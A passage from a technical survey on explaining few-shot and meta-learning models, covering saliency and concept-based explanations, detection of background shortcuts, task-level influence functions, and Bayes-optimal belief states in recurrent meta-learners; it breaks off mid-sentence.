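The location can also be misleading. Each position in a network's later layers summarises a patch of the image, and AffEx assigns the whole match to the corresponding point. If the features at a duck's body also contain information about the surrounding water, the map will highlight the duck even when the water produced the match. De Marinis and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the size of these patches. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a background shortcut.

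They also tested only tasks with one class, so their maps show why a region matched that class and not why it matched better than a competing one. For a ProtoNet that uses squared Euclidean distance, we can compare two classes directly. The score of class $k$ contains the term

$$2c_k^\top f(x) = \frac{2}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f(x_i)^\top f(x),$$

which is a sum over support pictures. Subtracting the scores of two classes gives each picture's share of the difference. An offset remains that depends on each class's pictures jointly, so the division is not complete.

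### Decoding a prototype into a picture

AutoProtoNet, by Sandoval-Segura and Lawson, adds a decoder to a ProtoNet so that users can look at the prototypes. The encoder's four convolutional blocks compress an 84-by-84-pixel miniImageNet picture into 1,600 numbers, and the decoder's four blocks turn these numbers back into a picture of the original size.

In each training episode, the program passes all the support and query pictures through both networks and measures the reconstruction loss $L_R$, the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. It also computes prototypes and the usual classification loss $L_C$ on the queries. Both networks then train on the sum

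$$L = L_C + \lambda L_R, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

After training, the program averages the support embeddings as usual and runs the resulting prototypes through the decoder. The user sees one picture for each class.

The decoder did not measurably reduce accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals for the ProtoNet and AutoProtoNet results below are all about ±0.5 points.

| Network | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-way 5-shot |
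|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 70.20% | 80.31% |
| AutoProtoNet | 70.61% | 80.16% |
| Encoder trained only to reconstruct | 36.83% | 46.08% |

The encoder trained only to reconstruct images did poorly, even though it was trained on the full ImageNet collection, which includes miniImageNet's test classes. An embedding can thus preserve enough information to reconstruct an image and still be a bad basis for comparing classes.

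On CIFAR-FS, the decoded prototypes were generally too blurry to show whether the model had learned a good representation. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson attribute this partly to the small, low-resolution original images. The network compresses these images by a factor of 12, from 3,072 colour values to 256 numbers, which is slightly less than the factor of about 13 for miniImageNet.

Even a sharp picture shows only what the prototype encodes. In the two-number example, the reduced-background model shrinks the background number to a tenth, but its decoder can multiply that number by ten before drawing. Both models would then produce identical pictures of their prototypes, backgrounds included, even though their predictions for the query differ.

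The decoder can also make the opposite error and leave out a detail that the classifier depends on. Reconstruction loss gives each pixel equal weight, and a 10-by-10-pixel signature makes up only 1.4% of a miniImageNet picture, so omitting it barely raises the loss. The prototype of several pictures is also an average, whereas the decoder was trained to redraw individual pictures, so a strange-looking result may come from the decoder's lack of training on averages.

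Another problem is that the reconstruction loss changes the embedding. It trains the encoder to keep details that an ordinary ProtoNet might discard, so the pictures explain AutoProtoNet, not an existing ProtoNet of the same design. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson used the pictures to help a person choose a better prototype, but left it to future work to study whether such pictures help people understand classifications.

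### Adding up distances over named concepts

Another approach is to build the classifier from parts that already have names. *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, 2020) introduced COMET, in which each concept is a mask $m_j$ that selects some of the input. For birds, the masks select boxes around 15 parts such as the beak, wing and tail.

1. For each concept $j$, a network $f_j$ embeds the selected part of every support picture.
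2. COMET averages these embeddings by class to get a prototype $c_k^{(j)}$ of, for example, a crow's beak.
3. It measures the distance from each part of the query to the corresponding prototype, and adds the distances:

$$D_k(x) = \sum_j d\big(f_j(x\circ m_j),\, c_k^{(j)}\big), \qquad p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{e^{-D_k(x)}}{\sum_{k'}e^{-D_{k'}(x)}}.$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that the mask sets everything outside the concept to zero. The user sees a list of concepts, ranked by how close the query is to the predicted class on each one.

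COMET was much more accurate than ProtoNet. On one-shot tasks, it scored 67.9% against ProtoNet's 57.1% for bird species, and 79.4% against 64.5% for cell types from mouse organs. Part of the gain on birds may come from combining several classifiers, since a group of five ordinary ProtoNets scored 64.0%. COMET's main drawback is the labelling it requires. Zarei and Komeili point out that it needs the location of each concept in the test pictures as well as the training pictures.

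The ranking can mislead because closeness to one class does not measure what separated that class from the others. The distances below are invented to show the problem.

| Concept | Distance to crow | Distance to raven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Wing | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Tail | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 13.7 | 5.7 |

COMET would answer "crow" and list the beak as the most important concept and the tail as the least. But the tail accounts for 88% of the difference between the classes. Without the beak, the probability of "crow" stays near 99.7%, while without the tail it drops to 67%. The last column would therefore better explain why the model chose crow over raven.

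### Selecting attributes for each task

Zarei and Komeili train a network to predict attributes from the whole picture, so they don't need to locate concepts. For birds there are 312 attributes, such as "white eye" and "black crown". The network needs attribute labels only during training.

For a new task, the program predicts the attributes of the support pictures and averages them within each class to form prototypes. A second network takes the prototypes as input and gives each attribute a weight $s_i$ of one or zero. The program then compares the query with each prototype using only the attributes whose weight is one. The user sees the selected attributes and their predicted values.

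The table gives accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

| Dataset | ProtoNet | All attributes | Selected attributes | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 53.8% | 52.4% | 56.3% | 97 of 312 |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 41.9% | 40.0% | 40.6% | 36 of 64 |
| SUN (scenes) | 63.7% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 53 of 102 |
| AWA (animals) | 44.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% | 40 of 85 |

Selecting attributes recovered part of the accuracy lost by using them. The method still scored 1.3 to 2.3 points below ProtoNet on three datasets, but it scored higher on birds. The explanations remain longer than most users will read, even after a penalty on the number of attributes cut the average for birds to 44, with 55.0% accuracy.

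### What a concept label guarantees

When COMET applies its mask to the input, the distance labelled with a concept can depend directly only on that concept's input features. In the experiments on mouse cells, each concept is a group of genes, and the network for that concept receives no other genes. Genes outside the group may still be correlated with those inside it.

The guarantee is weaker for birds. To save time, Cao and colleagues pass the whole picture through the network and apply the masks to the resulting features. They report similar accuracy whether they mask the picture or the features, and note that convolutional filters work locally. But in the standard version of this four-layer network, a feature in the last layer depends on a patch up to 46 pixels wide, in a picture 84 pixels wide. The "beak" features can therefore depend on a good deal of sky or water.

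COMET's accuracy does not show that the names matter much either. Cao and colleagues replaced the named gene groups with random ones, keeping the random groups that scored as most important on validation data. One-shot accuracy was 77.2%, 2.2 points below the result with the named groups and far above ProtoNet's 64.5%. Most of the benefit apparently came from splitting the input into many parts.

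There is some evidence that COMET's rankings of gene groups make biological sense. On average, its 20 highest-ranked groups for a cell type included 71% of the groups that a separate statistical analysis had linked to that type. This supports the rankings as descriptions of cell types, but removing a group would be a more direct test of whether a prediction depends on it.

In the attribute method, a label describes what the network learned to predict, which may differ from the parts of the picture it uses. In the animal dataset, every picture of a species has the same attribute labels. If whales are labelled "ocean", the network can learn to predict "ocean" from a whale's fins, even in a picture with no visible sea. It could also predict "hooves" from grass. The selected attributes in Zarei and Komeili's examples include "ocean", "water" and "plains", so a user can at least see that habitat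 may affect the prediction.

The predictions are also often wrong. On new bird species, the network was right about 78.8% of the attributes that were present and 76.7% of those that were absent. If one attribute in ten is present, only about 27% of the attributes it predicts as present will actually be there, because absent attributes outnumber present ones nine to one. The model may still classify well if it makes the same mistakes on the support pictures and the query, but the labels will mislead a user who takes them literally.

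The attribute values affect the model's answers. In a simulated intervention, Zarei and Komeili corrected a tenth of the selected attributes on misclassified bird queries, and accuracy rose from 56.3% to 60.3%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because they changed only queries that were already wrong. The result does not show which parts of the picture produced the values.

### When the needed concept is missing

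If the list of concepts lacks the one that separates two classes, the model must either fail to tell them apart or use other information. COMET always includes a concept that covers the whole input, so it can use anything the named parts omit. When Cao and colleagues ranked bird pictures by this concept, the most similar ones often shared a background. A background shortcut can therefore contribute to the total distance while being labeled only as "whole image".

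An explanation can also label information from the whole image as a part. If a bird's beak is not visible, COMET uses the whole-image prototype in its place, so the explanation still contains an entry for the beak, although no beak contributed to it.

Zarei and Komeili let their model use "unknown" attributes, learned features without names, alongside the named ones. They train these to help with classification while sharing as little information as possible with the named attributes. Another network determines whether the model uses them for each task. On one-shot bird tasks, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 60.5% when the model used only named attributes in about half the tasks and both kinds in the rest.

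To simulate a poor list, they kept a random tenth of the bird attributes. Accuracy was 48.1% with these alone and 58.6% with unknown attributes added, but only 28.3% of the tasks then had an explanation entirely in named terms. A practitioner can treat a low share as a sign that the list is inadequate. This check can miss problems, because the network learns to add unknown attributes when they improve accuracy. If "water" already separates the classes in the training tasks, a missing attribute of the bird would add little accuracy, so the network is unlikely to learn it.

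Zarei and Komeili suggest explaining the unknown attributes with heat maps, though they admit that such maps can be unreliable. For those attributes, the user must again guess which property of a highlighted region mattered.

### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

The methods so far are easiest to use when someone already suspects a particular feature. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help users who have no such suspicion. The study used ordinary image classifiers, with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

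Researchers taught some models a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added the same signal to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. A "spurious" model switched its prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and a "normal" model did so less than 10% of the time. They then tested three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for concepts chosen by the user, and rankings of influential training examples.

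When the researchers knew about the hospital tag and included it in the test picture, the maps highlighted it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the maps for hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. But maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. With the simplest gradient method on dogs, the normal model's map even matched the ideal better than the spurious model's, by 0.76 to 0.71. A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

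For an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on pictures without the signal. Most of the pixel maps had similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps differed. This is little help to a practitioner who has no normal copy of the model to compare with. The maps from two normal models trained separately might also differ by this much.

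They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings for the spurious model.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel map | 3 | 3 |
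| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat less confident in the spurious model, but only those who saw concept scores and knew what to look for rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Even so, practitioners should not treat an unremarkable explanation as evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

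Much of this probably applies to few-shot models. Their maps can also highlight conspicuous features that the model ignores, and a blurred background is no easier to see in a support picture than in an X-ray. The poor results of standard maps against De Marinis and colleagues' noisy mask also suggest this. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not test few-shot models, or explanations like AffEx that use the model's own matching scores.

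Few-shot users can inspect the whole support set for visible shortcuts because it contains only a handful of pictures. This doesn't help with a preference that the shared network acquired from earlier tasks.

### Checking an explanation by changing the evidence

A practitioner can test any of these explanations by changing what it highlights and running the model again. For a ProtoNet, the best measure to record is the margin, the distance to the nearest competing prototype minus the distance to the predicted one, because it can shrink considerably before the answer changes.

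1. Adapt the model to the original support set and record the margin for the query.
2. Change the highlighted evidence, for example by painting over a region of a support picture with a neutral texture.
3. Adapt the model again and record the new margin between the same two classes.
4. Make the same change to other regions of equal size, chosen at random within the object.
5. Restore the original picture, change everything except the highlighted region, and record the margin once more.

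If the explanation is faithful, step 2 should reduce the margin more than most of the changes in step 4 do, and step 5 should leave much of the margin intact. With 19 random regions, the highlighted one would have the largest effect by chance only one time in 20. The random regions should lie within the object because a map that only outlines the object, as the noisy mask does, can easily beat random patches of background.

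The same procedure works for the other explanations. If a decoded prototype shows water, you can replace the water in the support pictures and recompute the prototype. If COMET ranks the tail first, you can remove the term called "tail" from every class's total to test whether the answer depends on it, then edit the tail in the picture to test whether that term depends on the actual tail. For a selected attribute, you can set its weight to zero and separately edit the feature it names.

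In one example from De Marinis and colleagues, INSID3 recovered its full prediction from the top-ranked 1.3% of support pixels and lost it entirely when they removed those pixels. In another task, SANSA's prediction held while they removed the first 12% of the ranked pixels, then disappeared after they removed another 2.7%. If removing a small region has no effect, that may therefore mean only that enough other evidence remained, so it is worth removing progressively larger regions.

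In a third task, DCAMA still partly segmented a boat after its most influential support pixels were removed. De Marinis and colleagues suggest it may have used the surrounding sea. The practitioner could test this by replacing the sea in the support images, first with the boat intact and then with the boat removed.

How the evidence is removed also matters. De Marinis and colleagues set pixels to zero, which produces black areas unlike anything in the training pictures, and the model may react to those areas instead of to the missing evidence. If repeating the check with a blurred patch and with a neutral texture gives similar results, the choice of replacement is unlikely to explain them.

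Finally, the practitioner can change one property of a region at a time, such as the colour or shape of a beak, to test whether the prediction depends on that property.

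## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training tasks

If a model still calls the heron a landbird no matter which support pictures the user provides, the next step is to look for the training tasks responsible. Influence functions use the existing model to estimate how leaving out each task would change its behaviour. Measuring this directly for 8,192 tasks would take 8,192 training runs, each with a different task left out.

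### Giving one training item more weight

Influence functions come from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning. The method starts with a model whose parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training items. We give item $j$ slightly more weight by adding $\frac{\epsilon}{n}\ell_j$ to the average, where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that item, and ask how far the best parameters would move.

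At a minimum the gradient of the total loss is zero. It must be zero again at the new minimum, and differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_j$ measures how the loss on item $j$ changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. The same gradient moves the parameters further in directions where the average loss curves less.

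Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a test loss gives the rate at which that loss would change. A positive result means extra weight on the item raises the loss, so the item is harmful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) reverses the sign, so a high score marks an item whose removal should make the model less confident in its prediction. The rankings below also put helpful items first.

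A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the training items are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from $\theta$. The best $\theta$ is the average, 3. For the item 6, the gradient is $3-6=-3$ and the Hessian is 1, so the shift is $-\frac{1}{3}(-3)=1$. Removing the item corresponds to $\epsilon=-1$, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will fall from 3 to 2, but the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it extrapolates linearly from a very small change in the item's weight to its complete removal. In this example the error would shrink as the number of items grew.

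### From a training task to a test loss

Each training item for a few-shot model is a whole task, and training sets the meta-parameters $\omega$. Mitsuka and colleagues' method, TLXML, calculates the influence of training task $j$ on a new task $i$ in three steps.

1. It estimates how the meta-parameters would move if task $j$ counted slightly more:

$$I^{\text{meta}}(j) = -\frac{1}{M}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\omega L\big(A(S_j,\omega);Q_j\big).$$

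2. It passes this shift through the adaptation procedure, to find how the model adapted to task $i$ would change:

$$I^{\text{adpt}}(i,j) = \frac{\partial A(S_i,\omega)}{\partial\omega}\,I^{\text{meta}}(j).$$

3. It multiplies the result by the gradient of the loss on task $i$'s queries:

$$I^{\text{perf}}(i,j) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i;Q_i)\cdot I^{\text{adpt}}(i,j).$$

In MAML, the second step calculates how changing the starting weights would affect the weights after the gradient step. In a ProtoNet, it calculates how slightly changing the embedding network would move the prototypes.

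Only the first step needs the training tasks, so a developer can calculate $I^{\text{meta}}$ once and give it to users with the model, without sharing the training images.

The influence of a group of tasks is also the sum of their separate scores. Mitsuka and colleagues suggest grouping tasks that are too similar for a person to care about the difference, such as flipped and rotated copies of the same pictures. Grouping also helps when the model learned the same thing from hundreds of tasks. Each task may have a small score, because the model could still learn the same thing from the others, but the group can have a large one.

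### Keeping the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for each of the $q$ meta-parameters, so inverting it directly requires on the order of $q^3$ operations. Ordinary networks have this problem too, but meta-learning adds another because the loss depends on $\omega$ through the adapted model. Calculating the Hessian therefore requires the second derivative of each of the $p$ adapted weights with respect to every pair of meta-parameters. This is $pq^2$ numbers, or about 110 billion for a MAML network with only 4,803 weights.

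TLXML avoids these second derivatives with the Gauss-Newton approximation. For the usual classification loss, the Hessian is the sum of a part that contains only first derivatives of the network's outputs and a part that contains the second derivatives, each multiplied by the difference between a correct label and the predicted probability. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the positive and negative differences should roughly cancel, so TLXML drops the second part. This reduces the computation from the order of $pq^2$ to $pq$.

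On the 4,803-weight network, the exact calculation took 2.8 hours and the approximation took 90 seconds. With 10,275 weights, the exact calculation ran out of memory, while the approximation took 96 seconds. On networks small enough for both, the average correlation between exact and approximate scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. That is high enough to preserve the broad order of the tasks, but the top five tasks could differ between the two methods.

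### Flat directions

Besides being computationally demanding, the Hessian can be impossible to invert. If a network has more meta-parameters than its training tasks can determine, $\omega$ can move in some directions without changing the training loss. The curvature along these flat directions is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero.

Nearly flat directions also distort the score. Suppose a task's gradient has a component of size 0.1 in each of two directions, and the curvatures (the Hessian's eigenvalues) are 2 and 0.001. Leaving out the factor $1/M$, the shifts are 0.05 and 100, so a direction that barely affects the training loss dominates the score. If the second curvature were −0.001, the loss would curve downwards in that direction, so the model would not be at a minimum, and the shift of 100 would have the opposite sign.

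TLXML replaces the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which divides by the curvature in directions of high curvature and ignores the others. To decide how many directions to keep, Mitsuka and colleagues try several numbers and choose the one for which the scores best identify a training task when the same task is reused as a test.

### Do the scores pick out the right tasks?

That recognition test was also their first check of the method. Mitsuka and colleagues trained a MAML network of 1,285 parameters on 128 miniImageNet tasks until it had overfitted, then used each training task as a test task. The identical training task should rank first (rank 0). With the ordinary inverse of the Hessian, its average rank was 12.6, compared with 63.5 for a random order. The Hessian had 92 negative eigenvalues. Once they set these to zero and used the pseudo-inverse, the identical task came first in all 128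 tests. It still came first when they kept only 64 of the remaining 1,193 directions, so the exact number of directions kept was not critical.

A similar network trained on Omniglot had 428 negative eigenvalues, and the uncorrected formula gave an average rank of 66.0, no better than chance. Removing the negative eigenvalues improved the average rank to 7.8, and keeping 512 directions improved it to 0.8.

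The second check was harder than finding an exact copy and closer to what practitioners need. It tested whether the scores separate useful training tasks from useless ones. Mitsuka and colleagues trained a 63-parameter network to classify clusters of points on 1,024 training tasks, 128 of which were noise with random labels. The normal training tasks had a higher average score than the noise tasks for 113 of the 128 test tasks, compared with 64 expected by chance.

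They repeated this with larger networks and 8,192 training tasks, replacing the pictures in 1,024 of them with random pixels. Averaged over five training runs, the normal tasks had a higher average score than the noise tasks in 85.6 of 128 tests for MAML on miniImageNet and 94.0 on Omniglot. For ProtoNet, the figures were 95.6 on miniImageNet and 81.2 on Omniglot. The scores clearly contain information, but in about a quarter to a third of the tests they rated the noise tasks as more helpful on average, and someone tracing a single error could easily have one of those cases.

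Mitsuka and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks while keeping one eighth of them noise. These are the results for MAML on miniImageNet.

| Training tasks | Accuracy on new tasks | Tests, out of 128, in which normal tasks scored above noise |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.4% | 16.4 |
| 256 | 32.3% | 14.4 |
| 512 | 34.5% | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 36.8% | 99.6 |
| 2,048 | 43.5% | 73.4 |
| 4,096 | 52.0% | 89.2 |
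| 8,192 | 55.2% | 85.6 |

With 256 tasks or fewer, noise usually ranked above real pictures. Mitsuka and colleagues suggest that an overfitted model gets useful information from only a few similar tasks, while most other normal tasks do harm. If so, the scores are correct and the ranking results from overfitting. But the scores may instead be wrong for overfitted models, and only retraining without the normal tasks would show which explanation is right. ProtoNet and the Omniglot models did not show such a strong reversal. Practitioners should be wary of influence scores for any model that does much better on its training tasks than on new ones.

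### Comparing influence with similarity

For the third check, Mitsuka and colleagues built a dataset, FC60, in which training and test classes differ but belong to the same broad categories. For example, a model might train on bottles, bowls and cans and then be tested on cups and plates. Training tasks that share categories with a test task should have higher scores than the rest.

They compared TLXML with Task2Vec, which Achille, Lam and colleagues (2019) introduced to measure how similar two tasks are.

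1. Take one pretrained network, called the probe network, and keep its body fixed.
2. Train a new last layer for the task.
3. For each weight $w_m$ in the body, calculate the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to that weight:

$$F_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y\mid x)}{\partial w_m}\right)^2\right].$$

4. Average these values within each filter of the network, to get a list of numbers that represents the task.
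5. Compare two tasks by the cosine similarity of their lists.

All tasks have to use the same probe network because Fisher values from different networks are not comparable (*Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning*, 2022). Researchers also use Task2Vec to predict whether training on one task will help with another. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), Task2Vec did better at this than choosing the largest dataset.

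The table gives the share of 1,024 FC60 test tasks for which training tasks with shared categories had the higher average score. Chance would give 50%.

| Method | At least one shared category | At least two | At least three | Time for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLXML on MAML | 60% | 66% | 67% | 33 seconds |
| TLXML on ProtoNet | 64% | 66% | 69% | 56 seconds |
| Task2Vec, 8 training steps | 54% | 56% | 55% | 100 seconds |
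| Task2Vec, 64 training steps | 64% | 64% | 65% | 155 seconds |

TLXML performed about as well as the slower version of Task2Vec and ran three to five times as fast, not counting the work each method does on the training tasks in advance.

However, Task2Vec passes this test almost as well as TLXML does, even though it doesn't use the few-shot model. It would give the same list of similar tasks for a ProtoNet, a MAML model or a model that had trained on none of them. High scores for similar tasks therefore don't show whether TLXML measures influence or only resemblance.

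Retraining is a better test. Mitsuka and colleagues removed the 2,048 FC60 tasks with the lowest scores and retrained MAML from scratch. Accuracy rose by less than half a point, which was not statistically significant. However, a one-step update of the trained weights based on the same scores did raise accuracy significantly. They point out that the scores describe only the region around the final parameters, so a low-scoring task may not have been harmful throughout training.

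### Tracing influence to single pictures

One mislabelled picture can make a task harmful. In *Evaluating Data Influence in Meta Learning*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate influence for single pictures as well as tasks. (They are a different group from the Ren and colleagues who studied face attributes.)

The calculation depends on where in the training task the picture appeared. A query picture contributes directly to the loss that trains the meta-parameters, so its own gradient replaces the task's gradient in the formula. A support picture affects the meta-parameters only by changing the adapted model. Ren, Xie and colleagues therefore first estimate how giving the picture more weight would move the adapted parameters $\theta_k$ of its task,

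$$-H_{k,\text{in}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta_k),$$

where $z$ is the picture and $H_{k,\text{in}}$ is the Hessian of the support loss. They then calculate how this would change the task's pull on the meta-parameters. Because the same picture can appear in many episodes, a practitioner who wants its total influence has to add up its scores across them.

For whole tasks, their formula is close to TLXML's, but they add a small constant $\delta$ to every curvature instead of ignoring the flat directions. With $\delta=0.1$, the shift of 100 in the earlier example falls to about 1. A negative curvature smaller in size than $\delta$ also becomes positive. To save time, they approximate the inverse Hessian by summing a series of simpler products, and the inner Hessian with a method called EK-FAC. Mitsuka and colleagues say that an earlier version of the work replaced the Hessian with a diagonal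 matrix built from gradient sizes, and that this lacked a theoretical justification but was useful for finding harmful tasks in MAML models.

Ren, Xie and colleagues assume that the inner loop reaches a minimum of the support loss, whereas TLXML differentiates through the adaptation step the model actually takes. Their assumption suits methods that solve a small optimisation problem for each task better than it suits MAML, which stops after a few steps.

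Ren, Xie and colleagues tested their estimate against retraining by removing harmful tasks from an Omniglot model.

| Method | Accuracy after removal | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.08% | 317 seconds |
| Their task influence function | 78.04% | 66 seconds |
| TracIn | 76.90% | 375 seconds |
| Direct use of the ordinary influence formula | 54.22% | 7 seconds |

The low accuracy of the ordinary formula supports their argument that the calculation has to follow the adaptation. Their method came within about a point of the accuracy of retraining, in a fifth of the time. It also found mislabelled training data earlier than random checking did. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the estimated model makes the same errors as the retrained one. If there is only one suspect task and the model takes five minutes to retrain, it is better to retrain it than to estimate the result.

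TracIn, the third method in the table, avoids the Hessian by following training as it happens. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) describes a version for whole tasks. It saves the model's parameters $W_t$ at several points $t$ during training and adds up how well the gradients of the two tasks agree, weighted by the learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(W_t;T_k)\cdot\nabla L(W_t;T_{\text{test}}).$$

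If the gradients point the same way, a training step that helped task $k$ should also have helped the test task.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The ordinary influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but the negative eigenvalues show that even small networks had not reached one. Developers also often stop training early to prevent overfitting. Mitsuka and colleagues leave it to future work to develop an influence function for models that have not reached a minimum.

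Influence can also change during training. Lee et al. (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that an item's influence can switch between helpful and harmful as a model develops, and found such changes in a toy model. In language models, they found that influence shifted along with known stages of development. A score from the end of training can therefore miss a task from which the model learned a shortcut early on. TracIn includes the earlier stages, but it sums over them, so the effects of a task that first helped and later harmed the model can cancel out.

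Mitsuka and colleagues tested only MAML and ProtoNet, using networks with at most 28,896 parameters, while networks such as ResNet12 have millions. They argue that a list of influential tasks should be easier for non-experts to understand than a heat map, because people naturally explain behaviour by past experience, but they did not study whether such a list helps anyone. Their argument is plausible for tasks with recognisable themes, but less so for randomly drawn episodes, where one influential task might combine bottles, lizards, bridges, roses and beds.

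### From a list of tasks to a feature

In one FC60 example, the training task that TLXML ranked first shared two categories with the test task, reptiles and large outdoor structures. The score measures the combined effect of everything in the task, so a user can't tell from it which features mattered. The model may have learned about scales or walls, but reptile pictures may also share sandy backgrounds, and pictures of buildings usually include sky.

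The chain of derivatives works for any smooth measure of the model's behaviour. A practitioner who suspects that the model relies on backgrounds can therefore replace the ordinary test loss with the loss on mismatched queries minus the loss on matched ones. The derivative of this difference is the difference of the two derivatives, so each training task needs only two ordinary calculations. The invented figures below show changes in loss when a task is given slightly more weight in training.

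| Training task | Matched loss | Mismatched loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks and hens on varied backgrounds | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Ducks on water, hens on grass | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Random noise | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

The last column shows that the second bird task increases the model's reliance on backgrounds, although both bird tasks are helpful by the matched loss alone. Neither Mitsuka and colleagues nor Ren, Xie and colleagues report having tested scores of this kind, so a practitioner should first try them on a model with a planted shortcut.

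Even a high value in the last column could have a cause other than the backgrounds, such as the ducks' poses. To check, the practitioner can put the ducks and hens from that task on neutral backgrounds and recalculate the value from the edited task's gradient, using the same trained model and formula. If the value falls close to zero, but stays high when the birds are edited instead, the backgrounds are the likely cause. The formula estimates only small changes around the final model, so the last step is to retrain with the edited tasks and measure the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy again.

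## Identifying the rule learned by models that adapt without changing weights

Recurrent networks and language models that learn from examples in their input have no explicit adaptation rule to read and no adapted weights to examine. A practitioner has to find out what the model stores about the current task, how it updates this information, and how it turns it into an answer. Researchers have made most progress on problems simple enough to have a known best solution, which they can compare the model with.

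### What an ideal learner has to remember

Suppose a model watches flips of a coin with an unknown bias and has to predict the next one. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the best prediction after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

After heads, tails, heads, this gives 3/5. A predictor that follows this formula is called Bayes-optimal, because it uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities in the best possible way. It only has to remember the number of heads and the number of tails, since the order of the flips makes no difference.

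In many problems the ideal learner remembers probabilities instead of counts. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example called Tiger. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (a loss of 100 points) and the other a treasure (a gain of 10). It can open a door, or give up one point to listen for the tiger. In the easier version, the sound comes from the tiger's side 80% of the time.

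At first, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. After one sound from the left, the probability that it is on the left is 80%. Opening the right-hand door would then earn an average of $0.8\times10-0.2\times100=-12$ points, so the agent should listen again. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 94% and the average to about +3.5 points. This probability is the agent's belief state, and it summarizes everything useful in the agent's history.

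Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that a recurrent learner's hidden state works as a belief state about which task it faces. They compared RL², the recurrent method described earlier, with an agent whose memory they erased after each attempt. To compensate, they gave that agent the task's identity from the second attempt onwards.

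One task had two slot-machine arms, only one of which ever paid out. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then always chose the paying arm, averaging 9.5 points in ten pulls. They also behaved the same way in a corridor with a goal at one end. RL² must therefore carry enough information from one attempt to the next to identify the task. However, an agent that repeats its last choice if it paid and switches if it didn't would also average 9.5 on the slot machines without representing any probabilities, so we have to examine the hidden state directly to find out what it contains.

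### The state-mapping test

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) treats the trained network and the ideal agent as two state machines. A state machine has a current state, a rule for updating that state after each input, and a rule for producing an output. Researchers were extracting such machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. One machine simulates another if a fixed mapping translates the second machine's states into states of the first, so that the same inputs always lead to corresponding states and identical outputs.

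Mikulik and colleagues used ten prediction problems, including coin flips, and four problems with two slot-machine arms. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The recurrent network's hidden state had 64 numbers for the prediction problems and 512 for the slot-machine problems, while the ideal agent needed only two to four.

1. Give both agents the same inputs. In the slot-machine problems, the trained network chooses the arms, and the ideal agent receives the same choices and rewards.
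2. Record both states at every step. Compress the network's state to as many numbers as the ideal state has, keeping the directions in which it varies most.
3. Use 500 episodes to train a small translator network $\phi$, which predicts the ideal agent's state from the compressed one.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure the state error, which is the average squared distance between the translated state and the ideal agent's actual state:

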